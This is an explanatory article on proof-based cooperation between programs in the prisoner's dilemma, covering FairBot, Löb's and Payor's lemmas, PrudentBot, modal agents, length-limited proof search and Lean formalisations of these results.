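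This asymmetry comes from FairBot's rule, not from a general bias in logic towards cooperation. A program that *defects* if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself. A proof that the copy defects would make the program defect too, and the two are identical, so by Löb's theorem both defect.

Mutual defection is also not a consistent outcome. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The code makes PA prove p ↔ □p. The statement 0 = 0 meets this condition, because PA proves both that 0 = 0 and that it has a proof of it. The statement 0 = 1 does not, because PA would have to prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1. That would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. *Provability Logic* shows that whenever a statement refers to itself only inside □, any two solutions are provably equivalent.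 So p is equivalent to 0 = 0, and FairBot cooperates.

Under Slepnev's original rule, a program cooperates if it finds a proof that its choice matches its opponent's, and otherwise defects. A reader objected that "cooperate if and only if my choice matches yours" has no consistent solution against a rock that always defects. If the player defects, the choices match and it should have cooperated; if it cooperates, they no longer match. Slepnev's programs avoid this contradiction because they act on whether a match is proved, rather than whether it is true. Against the rock, such a program defects, so the choices do match, but it never finds a proof of this. If it did, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false.

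### Different languages and different axioms

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different ways of coding texts as numbers. PA only needs to be able to prove, from each program's text, that the program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates.

The two programs can rely on different axioms. Suppose FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a system T₁ and FairBot₂ in a system T₂, both of which contain all of PA, and let □ still mean provability in PA. If PA proves that FairBot₁ cooperates, T₂ proves it too, so FairBot₂ cooperates. Thus □A → B, and by the same reasoning □B → A. PA proves both implications, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both programs cooperate, and each program finds that proof in its own system. Slepnev used a similar method in 2010, counting a statement as proved only if both programs' systems prove it.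 Barasz and colleagues give a more general condition, which is that the two systems share a core in which Löb's theorem holds and which can confirm the programs' rules.

Two FairBots can cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other. Suppose one uses PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. The second system is free of contradictions if PA is, because PA cannot refute the added axiom. The two FairBots cooperate because the proof they need uses only PA.

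FairBot's safety is less robust to bad axioms. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 will always defect, because PA has no such proof. But the system with the false axiom proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA proves 0 = 1. The FairBot that uses this system therefore proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates itself, and gets 0. Like FairBot, this opponent is idealised as having an unlimited search. A FairBot that uses a consistent system would still be safe against opponents that always halt.

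### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem takes some work to prove, mostly because of the helper statement. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead uses a result by James Payor whose proof doesn't need that statement. Let E be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Payor's lemma is that if PA proves □(□E → E) → E, then PA proves E.

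*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) reads □E → E as the claim that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy, and a six-line proof shows from this that the group will cooperate.

| Line | PA proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E → (□E → E) | True of any statement E | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
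| 2 | □E → □(□E → E) | Necessitation and distribution | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□E → E) → E | The lemma's assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □E → E | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□E → E) | Necessitation, from line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy |
| 6 | E | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so anyone who already accepts that theorem can get E from line 4 at once. Payor's last two lines reach E without the theorem, a helper statement, or internal necessitation. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

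To use the lemma, a designer has to change what the program searches for. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates, while each member of the group in Critch's version searches for a proof of □E → E, the statement that if the group's cooperation is provable, it will happen. If each member cooperates when it finds such a proof, the group meets the lemma's assumption, and everyone cooperates. Critch proves this for three agents whose proof systems may be different extensions of PA. In that proof, □E means that all three systems prove E.

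Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives a rule for two players. The first program cooperates if it can prove □A → B, where A again stands for its own cooperation and B for the opponent's. Loosely, it must prove that the opponent would cooperate if the first program's cooperation were provable. If the opponent is an ordinary FairBot, □A → B is the opponent's own rule, so PA can prove it from the code and the first program cooperates. PA can also prove that the first program cooperates, which gives □A, so FairBot cooperates too.

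Two programs that both use Payor's rule also cooperate. If PA proves A, it also proves the weaker statement □B → A. The second program cooperates when it finds a proof of that statement, so PA proves □A → B, and the first program cooperates. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the second program cooperates.

One commenter on Critch's post worried about a loophole. In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So if a program could prove that its own cooperation is unprovable, it would have a proof of □A → B whatever the opponent did, and it would cooperate with a defector. This can't happen, because PA can never prove that it lacks a proof of A. The same limit prevents PA from proving that FairBot defects, which blocks the argument for mutual defection.

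Another comment in the same discussion shows that the new rule and FairBot's rule are equivalent. If PA proves B, then it also proves the weaker □A → B, so the new program cooperates. Conversely, if the new program cooperates, then PA proves □A → B. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves A, and then □A. From □A and □A → B, it derives B. The new program therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent does. With unlimited proofs, Payor's approach gives a shorter and perhaps clearer proof of cooperation, but the program acts just as FairBot would against every opponent.

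Payor came to doubt how different the two approaches are. While writing the post, he noticed that its main device resembles Löb's theorem, and he used the device to prove the theorem. He later added that he still thought his constructions had a better foundation, though he had no good explanation for why.

The difference may matter more when programs have degrees of confidence instead of proofs. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) points out that PA proves □A → A exactly when it proves A. Nothing like this holds for ordinary belief, since a forecaster can be nearly certain that their forecasts of rain are accurate and still think rain unlikely. This makes Löb's argument hard to extend to probabilities. Payor's lemma looks more promising, although the post doesn't give a working decision rule.

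According to the same post, cooperation through Löb's theorem can depend on whether a program uses PA or PA+1. Two plain FairBots cooperate even when one uses PA and the other uses PA+1. But the difference can matter for more elaborate programs such as PrudentBot, which has to check one of its two conditions in a stronger system than the other.

### The cost of cooperating with everyone who cooperates

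FairBot cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent cooperates, whatever the reason for that cooperation. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot, like Oesterheld's simulating program, cooperates with it and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. The table compares FairBot's payoffs with the most that any program could earn against the same opponent.

| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Most any program could earn |
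|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Another FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot earns one unit less than the best possible payoff against both CliqueBot and CooperateBot. The shortfall against CliqueBot is hard to avoid, since only an exact copy of CliqueBot could earn 2. The shortfall against CooperateBot comes from FairBot's own rule, and Payor's version has the same shortfall.

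LaVictoire thinks this loss is serious for a reason similar to Filan's point about the water bottle. A program that follows FairBot's rule would make concessions to rocks because they happened not to fall on it. He makes one exception for things that cannot respond to a player's choice but whose welfare the player cares about. A player who cares enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

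## PrudentBot and the general theory of modal agents

FairBot gives up one unit every time it meets CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues expected some readers to see this as a merit, since FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. They reply that it is too easy to picture CooperateBot as a trusting person, and give an example in which nobody would feel obliged to cooperate.

You have caught a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", in a loose sense. It could mutate and make you ill enough to need hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak. Cold viruses very rarely do this. On paper this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which you cooperate with the virus by going out and it cooperates with you by staying mild. The virus plays CooperateBot, because it stays mild whatever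 you do. Under FairBot's rule, you would return the virus's cooperation by going out and infecting your friends.

Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they intend the point to apply generally. Agents aren't clearly separated from everything else in the world, and with enough imagination almost anything can be described as a CooperateBot. They would treat a virus differently if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because there would be something to negotiate about.

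This argument is convincing for viruses and rocks but less so for programs that somebody wrote, because other programs may respond to how a player treats CooperateBot. A reader of LaVictoire's announcement described a ladder of such programs, much like the list that Oesterheld imagined. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move.

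A program that exploits CooperateBot scores 3 at level 0. Level 1 copies that defection, so the program's best reply is to defect too, for 1, and the same happens at every level above. Its total against levels 0 to n is 3 + n. FairBot cooperates at level 0, so level 1 and every level above cooperate with it, for a total of 2(n + 1). The totals are equal at n = 1, and FairBot's is higher from n = 2 onwards. LaVictoire accepted the example but said he would still defect against the whole ladder unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thinks of as occurring naturally. So whether to exploit CooperateBot depends partly on which opponents a program is likely to meet, which can't be deduced by logic.

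### PrudentBot's two searches

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that keeps FairBot's good properties but defects against CooperateBot. An earlier attempt, called Masquerade, came close but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. According to LaVictoire, they found nothing better until two of them, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, had written a computer program that works out how such agents play each other. They then arrived at PrudentBot:

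```
PrudentBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PrudentBot's search in PA follows FairBot's rule, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason. Its search in PA+1 looks for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which screens out opponents that would cooperate with anything. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so no sound system can prove that it defects there. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

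FairBot passes the DefectBot test because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot then each need only a proof that the other cooperates, so Löb's theorem leads to mutual cooperation, as it does between two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way.

PrudentBot and FairBot are therefore in equilibrium with each other. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* calls this a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can switch together and make some of its members better off without making another worse off. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation together. FairBot and PrudentBot already get 2 each, and one can get more only if the other gets 0.

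### Modal agents and rank

FairBot and PrudentBot both act on what they can prove about their opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues call programs of this kind modal agents. Write X(Z) for the statement that X cooperates with Z. FairBot's rule is then

FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot).

To write PrudentBot's rule the same way, let ⊥ stand for a contradiction and ¬ for "not". The statement that PA is consistent is ¬□⊥, and PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from ¬□⊥. So

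PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

In general, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank below k and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every action in φ must lie inside a box. This excludes rules such as "do whatever the opponent does" but allows rules such as "cooperate if the opponent *provably* cooperates".

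An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent acts towards it. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it also considers how its opponent acts towards DefectBot. Since an agent may refer only to agents of lower rank, two agents can't be defined in terms of each other. One reader pointed out that self-reference could handle such pairs. LaVictoire replied that he wanted it to be decidable whether a given agent is modal.

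Modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, then every modal agent treats them alike, even if their source code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

### Computing a match on a chain of worlds

Filling in a table one column at a time is enough to determine how two modal agents play each other, without searching for proofs.

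Modal formulas can be evaluated on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, every statement about an action is either true or false, and "and", "not" and "if … then" have their usual meanings. The formula □p is true at a world exactly when p is true at every lower-numbered world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □p is true there for every p, even a contradiction. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At every other world, □⊥ is false. PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and the series continues in the same way. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. More generally, at world n, PA+n is the weakest inconsistent system in the series.

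In fact all these systems are consistent, so the truth lies above every world in the chain. A program's real action is the value its statement finally settles on. The value has to settle because a match involves a finite number of boxes and each can change only once. After p has failed at one world, □p is false at every higher world. If no box changes between one world and the next, none will change later, and the calculation can stop.

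The chain also shows which system can prove a result. PA proves the statements that are true at every world, and PA+1 proves those true from world 1 upwards. PrudentBot's DefectBot test uses PA+1, so world 0 does not affect it.

The table gives four matches. Each entry says whether the statement "the program cooperates with this opponent" is true at that world.

| Program and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Action |
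|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | true | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against itself | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | true | true | false | defects |

FairBot cooperates with its copy at a world if the copy cooperates at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there. They therefore cooperate at world 1 as well, and the same reasoning extends to every higher world. This induction replaces Löb's theorem in the proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy.

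Against DefectBot, FairBot's rule reduces to □⊥, which is true at world 0 and false at every later world. FairBot defects, but not at world 0, so PA can't prove its defection, while PA+1 can.

The match between two PrudentBots depends on how PrudentBot plays against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where every box is true, and defects from world 1 onwards because DefectBot never cooperates. PrudentBot also cooperates with its copy at world 0. It cooperates again at world 1, because the copy cooperated at world 0 and the DefectBot test, which skips world 0, has nothing to check. At world 2 the test covers world 1, where the copy defects against DefectBot as required, so PrudentBot still cooperates. It cooperates at every higher world for the same reasons.

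CooperateBot also passes at worlds 0 and 1, because the DefectBot test has nothing to check there. From world 2 up, the test includes world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. The test therefore fails, and PrudentBot defects.

*A primer on provability logic* explains that equations of this kind have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, so the procedure gives a single answer. According to the primer, a computer can decide whether the logic proves any given formula, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas. The formulas in these matches are short, and Barasz and Herreshoff's program, which LaVictoire and colleagues describe as efficient, checked the examples in the original paper.

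### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger system

If both of PrudentBot's searches used plain PA, the DefectBot test would also cover world 0. Every boxed formula is true there, so this altered PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. Its copy therefore fails the test from world 1 onward, and it defects against the copy at all of those worlds. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the altered PrudentBot loses FairBot's cooperation too.

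In terms of proofs, the DefectBot test needs PA+1 because PA alone can't prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

Strengthening the DefectBot test further doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because the search for a proof that the opponent cooperates already prevents that. It also lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. PrudentBot(a, b) denotes a version that uses PA+a for the cooperation search and PA+b for the DefectBot test, so the original is PrudentBot(0, 1). Two versions cooperate if each one's DefectBot test uses a system that can prove the consistency of the system in the other's cooperation search.

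PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) fail this condition. PrudentBot(1, 2) ignores world 0 when it looks for cooperation, so it still cooperates with DefectBot at world 1, where PrudentBot(0, 1) already checks for this. The two PrudentBots therefore defect against each other, even though two FairBots with the same difference in axioms would cooperate. LaVictoire suggested using a version such as PrudentBot(0, 100), which cooperates with both PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(99, 1000). He saw no simple disadvantage to it.

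### Why PrudentBot asks about a third program

Testing how the opponent would play against DefectBot seems arbitrary, since DefectBot isn't in the game. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post that uses possible worlds to study proof-based cooperation, one reader calls this part of the design "a little hacked". It would be neater to test only how the opponent responds to PrudentBot.

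Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0 both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

The chain of worlds gives a short proof. Suppose that X has rank 0 and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so X(FairBot) is true at every world. FairBot's cooperation with X is the statement □X(FairBot), which is therefore also true at every world, as is CooperateBot's cooperation with X. The action of a rank 0 agent depends only on how its opponent acts towards it. Since FairBot and CooperateBot act the same way towards X at every world, X cooperates with both.

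The theorem rules out several attractive alternatives to PrudentBot. One reader of LaVictoire's announcement proposed a program that defects if it can prove a contradiction, otherwise cooperates if it can prove that its action will match its opponent's, and otherwise defects. This program is unexploitable, cooperates with its copy and defects against CooperateBot. But at world 0 it defects while FairBot cooperates, so the two actions don't match there, and both programs defect from world 1 onwards.

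*Yet more modal combat* uses two proof systems instead. Its program defects if the weaker system proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates if the stronger system proves it. With PA as the weaker system and PA+1 as the stronger, the program defects against a copy of itself at world 0 and cooperates from world 1 onwards, so two copies cooperate. It also defects against CooperateBot, but it and the ordinary FairBot defect against each other.

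The post on Payorian cooperation tries a design that depends on two hypotheticals, whether the opponent would cooperate if there were a proof of the agent's cooperation and whether it would defect if there were a proof of the agent's defection. Its author later realised that this design fails against FairBot, because FairBot's defection depends on the assumption that PA is consistent, which is missing inside the hypothetical. The author said this made it easier to see why PrudentBot needs PA+1.

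The reader who proposed the matching rule defended it by arguing that if FairBot's axioms were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and the right response would be to exploit it, as the matching program would. FairBot can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent, so it can't prove that the matching program will cooperate, and it defects. On this view the fault lies with FairBot, which defects because of how others would treat it if its axioms were inconsistent. LaVictoire found this interesting but still thought that a good decision theory should be able to cooperate with FairBot. The theorem shows that a rank-0 agent must give up one of the two goals, but it doesn't show which goal matters more.

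### Obstacles to a best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and as well against DefectBot and FairBot. Could it be the best possible program?

No program is best against all opponents, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. That opponent has to recognise X's text, which modal agents can't do, so this argument doesn't rule out a best program among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding one.

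TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It gives CooperateBot a payoff of 2 and PrudentBot only 1. An unexploitable program always defects against DefectBot, so no unexploitable program can get TrollBot to cooperate. *Modal combat*, an explanatory article on the mathematics reference site Arbital, leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. TrollBot in fact defects against itself. The statement that it cooperates with DefectBot is true only at world 0, so the statement that it cooperates with itself is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 onwards.

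The problem extends beyond TrollBot. If two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Arbital's remark that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot is therefore too strong. Against a program that cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 1.

A reader of LaVictoire's announcement gave another example. UnfairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X *defects* against UnfairBot. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it. To do so, it would have to cooperate with FairBot at every world and defect against UnfairBot at every world. But every boxed formula is true at world 0, so a modal agent must act the same way there against all opponents. PrudentBot gets 2 from FairBot and 1 from UnfairBot, for a total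 of 3, while DefectBot gets 1 and 3, for a total of 4.

In response to TrollBot, LaVictoire considers a weaker standard, under which a program is optimal if it makes the right decision in each match, even if some opponents punish it for decisions it would make in other matches. PrudentBot is right to defect against TrollBot, since TrollBot will defect anyway. But JustBot and WaitFairBot still pose problems for this standard.

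JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. Its rule is

JustBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot),

and the right-hand side is exactly FairBot's own rule. JustBot and FairBot therefore take the same action against every opponent. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they also treat JustBot and FairBot alike. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot, and so it cooperates with JustBot too. No modal agent can exploit JustBot.

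However, a program that reads text can easily exploit JustBot. Consider a program that cooperates only with an opponent whose text is exactly FairBot's. PA can prove that this program cooperates with FairBot, since that takes only a comparison of texts. JustBot finds the proof and cooperates. But the program defects against JustBot, whose text differs from FairBot's because it contains FairBot's code as a fixed reference, while FairBot refers to itself by quining.

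| | FairBot | JustBot |
|---|---|---|
| Its payoff against the program that recognises FairBot's text | 2 | 0 |
| The other program's payoff | 2 | 3 |

FairBot and JustBot both check how their opponent will treat FairBot, but only FairBot is checking the match it is playing. An opponent that can tell the two apart can therefore defect against JustBot while cooperating with FairBot. This is the best response to JustBot, with a payoff of 3. No modal agent can do this, so every modal agent gets at most 2 against JustBot.

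WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number K. Member K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. On the chain, it defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does. At each later world, it behaves like a FairBot, cooperating if the opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K upwards.

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omitted the proof because it had grown too long, but its main step is short. Let X be such an agent, and choose K large enough that X's defection against DefectBot has settled by world K. X's action at world K depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, and WaitFairBot and DefectBot act identically against everyone at those worlds. So X defects against WaitFairBot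 at world K. WaitFairBot checks world K at every later world, so it never cooperates with X.

For any particular K, some program does better. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot, because that system excludes all the worlds at which WaitFairBot is still defecting. But it fails against the next member of the family. Each modal agent relies on a finite number of systems, and for a large enough K, WaitFairBot still defects at worlds that none of them excludes.

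An agent could try to solve this by cooperating with any opponent it can't predict. LaVictoire rejects the idea because it would encourage programs to make themselves unpredictable and then defect. A program can still cooperate with some opponents that use stronger systems. He describes a FairBot variant that searches for proofs up to a very high level but acts at once if it finds one at a low level. PrudentBot can work out what this variant will do in their match, and the two cooperate.

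Barasz and colleagues conclude that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some opponents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, don't respond to predictions, and others, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, respond to them sensibly. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they offer no formal argument for this. Their expectation is a claim about which programs exist, much like LaVictoire's claim that CooperateBots are more common than the higher levels of the ladder.

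They left open whether there is still a useful definition of "best". One suggestion was to let agents reason about *all* programs of a certain kind, for example by asking whether an opponent is unexploitable, which no modal formula can express. A later commenter on the Arbital article is more pessimistic, and thinks the evidence now points against any deeply useful form of optimality among modal agents. The commenter has moved most of their decision theory work to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

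## Proof search with limited length, and whether different designs cooperate

The modal agents described so far are idealised, but a computer could run DupocBot, the length-limited version of FairBot. Its name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it searches all strings of up to k characters for such a proof.

DupocBot is no less safe than FairBot despite the limit, since it still cooperates only after finding a proof. But two copies might no longer cooperate with each other, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a suitable proof exists but doesn't guarantee that it fits into k characters. The designer can't measure the proof and raise k to fit, because k is part of the program's text, and raising it changes the statement to be proved.

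Both programs cooperate when k is large enough. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

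Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let A[k] be a family of statements, one for each k. The case needed here is:

If the system proves that □ₖA[k] → A[k] for all k above some number, then A[k] has a proof of at most k characters for every k above some threshold.

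Let A[k] be the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A[k] within its limit, so □ₖA[k] → A[k]. For every k above the threshold, a proof of A[k] exists within the limit, so both copies find it and cooperate.

The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem freely uses the rule that if PA proves A, then PA proves that it proves A. When proof length is limited, each use of this rule adds characters that count toward the limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell therefore assume that a proof of ℓ characters can be checked by another proof of at most e·ℓ characters, where e is a constant. They also assume that the system can express any computable function, can introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof, and can write the number k in about log k characters, just as a million takes seven digits in decimal notation.

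The argument again uses a helper statement, H[k], which reads "if this statement has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then A[k]", where g(k) is much smaller than k.

1. Suppose H[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Another proof, of at most e·g(k) characters, checks it. Together they yield A[k], after a few more lines that mention k.
2. If the combined proof has at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so A[k] is true.
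3. The system has now shown that if H[k] has a proof within the allowance, A[k] is true. This is H[k] itself. The reasoning is the same for every large k, so one general proof of fixed length covers them all.
4. Applying the general proof to a particular k takes only about log k extra characters. For large k the total is below g(k), so H[k] does have a proof within the allowance.
5. By steps 1 and 2, A[k] has a proof of at most k characters, and both copies cooperate.

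The allowance must grow faster than any multiple of log k, but e·g(k) must not exceed k. The square root of k meets both conditions.

Duclaux and colleagues replace the assumption about how much work checking takes with a theorem about a specific proof system. They prove that the work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. An allowance of √k is then far too large, since (√k)¹⁶ = k⁸. An allowance of (log k)² still works, because (log k)³² is smaller than k once k is large enough.

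### How large k must be, and what the search costs

"Eventually" can mean a very large k. Even if the work of checking were exactly ℓ¹⁶, (log₂ k)³² would stay below k only once k passed 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The threshold is this large because the estimates are generous, and two DupocBots may well cooperate at a far smaller k.

Nobody has yet worked out an explicit threshold. One of Levine's open problems for mathematicians is how much longer the proof of a Löbian conclusion has to be than the proof of its assumption. He writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two fully written-out programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Payor's lemma might help, because it gives shorter proofs of cooperation.

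The search is very slow if the program tries strings in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 100ᵏ strings of length k, or 10²⁰ when k is 10. But Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The researchers also conjecture that two DupocBots could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, which uses rules of thumb to decide what to try next.

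Searching in a better order speeds up only the searches that succeed. Against DefectBot no proof of cooperation exists, so a program that follows DupocBot's rule literally has to try every string up to the length limit before it defects.

### CupodBot

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule:

```
CupodBot with limit k (opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
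       "the opponent defects against CupodBot":
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

When k is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, just as two programs with the same rule and no limit on proof length do. Many readers of Critch, Dennis and Russell expected CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot. They expected this because CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so no opponent ever gets 0 by cooperating with it, while DupocBot only ensures that it doesn't get 0 itself.

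Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, for large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They could not prove it, because they found no self-fulfilling statement to which they could apply the bounded theorem. They also considered a symmetry argument, which requires the two programs to be exact mirror images. One would then cooperate and the other defect, and DupocBot would have to be the defector because it is unexploitable. The programs aren't exact mirror images, because exchanging the letters C and D in them does not exchange the letters inside the proof checker.

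If proof length is unlimited, the chain of worlds used for modal agents quickly gives the outcome. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From world 1 onwards, DupocBot defects because CupodBot's defection at world 0 rules out a proof of cooperation, and CupodBot cooperates because DupocBot's cooperation at world 0 rules out a proof of defection. This agrees with the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because a system can often prove facts about limited searches that it cannot prove about unlimited ones.

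### Swapping the two actions

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem with a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They add two symbols to PA, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom stating that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They also include the same axiom with the symbols exchanged.

If we exchange the two symbols throughout any proof in this system, the result is a valid proof with the same number of symbols. The rules of logic and the axioms of PA don't mention either symbol, so steps that use them remain valid. The new axiom becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. So a statement has a proof of length at most k if and only if the exchanged statement does.

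Exchanging the actions in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, produces CupodBot with the same limit. But statements of arithmetic refer to programs by code numbers, which ordinarily contain no action symbols. The exchange would therefore turn "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" into "CupodBot defects against DupocBot" while leaving the programs unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by giving each program a name that contains the action symbols, constructed so that exchanging the symbols produces the name of the exchanged program.

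Whenever a program searches for a proof of a statement, its exchanged version now searches for a proof of the exchanged statement with the same length limit, so the two searches succeed or fail together. Exchanging both programs in a match therefore reverses both actions.

Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. If we swap cooperation and defection in both programs, DupocBot becomes CupodBot and plays the opposite of a, while CupodBot becomes DupocBot. This is the same match with the seats changed, so CupodBot still plays b. Therefore b is the opposite of a, and exactly one of the two cooperates. It can't be DupocBot, because DupocBot is never exploited. So DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k, not only for large ones.

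DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the length limit, so both searches fail.

The result depends on the two limits being equal. A CupodBot with a vastly larger limit could find a proof that lists every step of DupocBot's failed search, and it would then defect. The result also depends on the proof system, which Duclaux and colleagues designed to treat cooperation and defection alike. But Critch, Dennis and Russell had asked about any system that meets their assumptions. If the axioms specified that cooperation is 1, swapping the two actions in a proof might make it slightly longer, and the two searches might not always agree.

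### Checking the theory in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4 as well as in ordinary mathematics. An earlier formalisation, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs with limited proof search and the 45 matches they can play, including each program's match against a copy of itself. People wrote the original proofs, and an automated system later reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help.

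The newer formalisation also covers the proof system itself. It has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 are for the theorem about how much work it takes to check proofs. Language models wrote most of the code in about two months, but this doesn't make it less reliable, because Lean checks every proof. A reader has to trust Lean, an existing logic library and ten definitions, including the definitions of proof length and of what a program plays.

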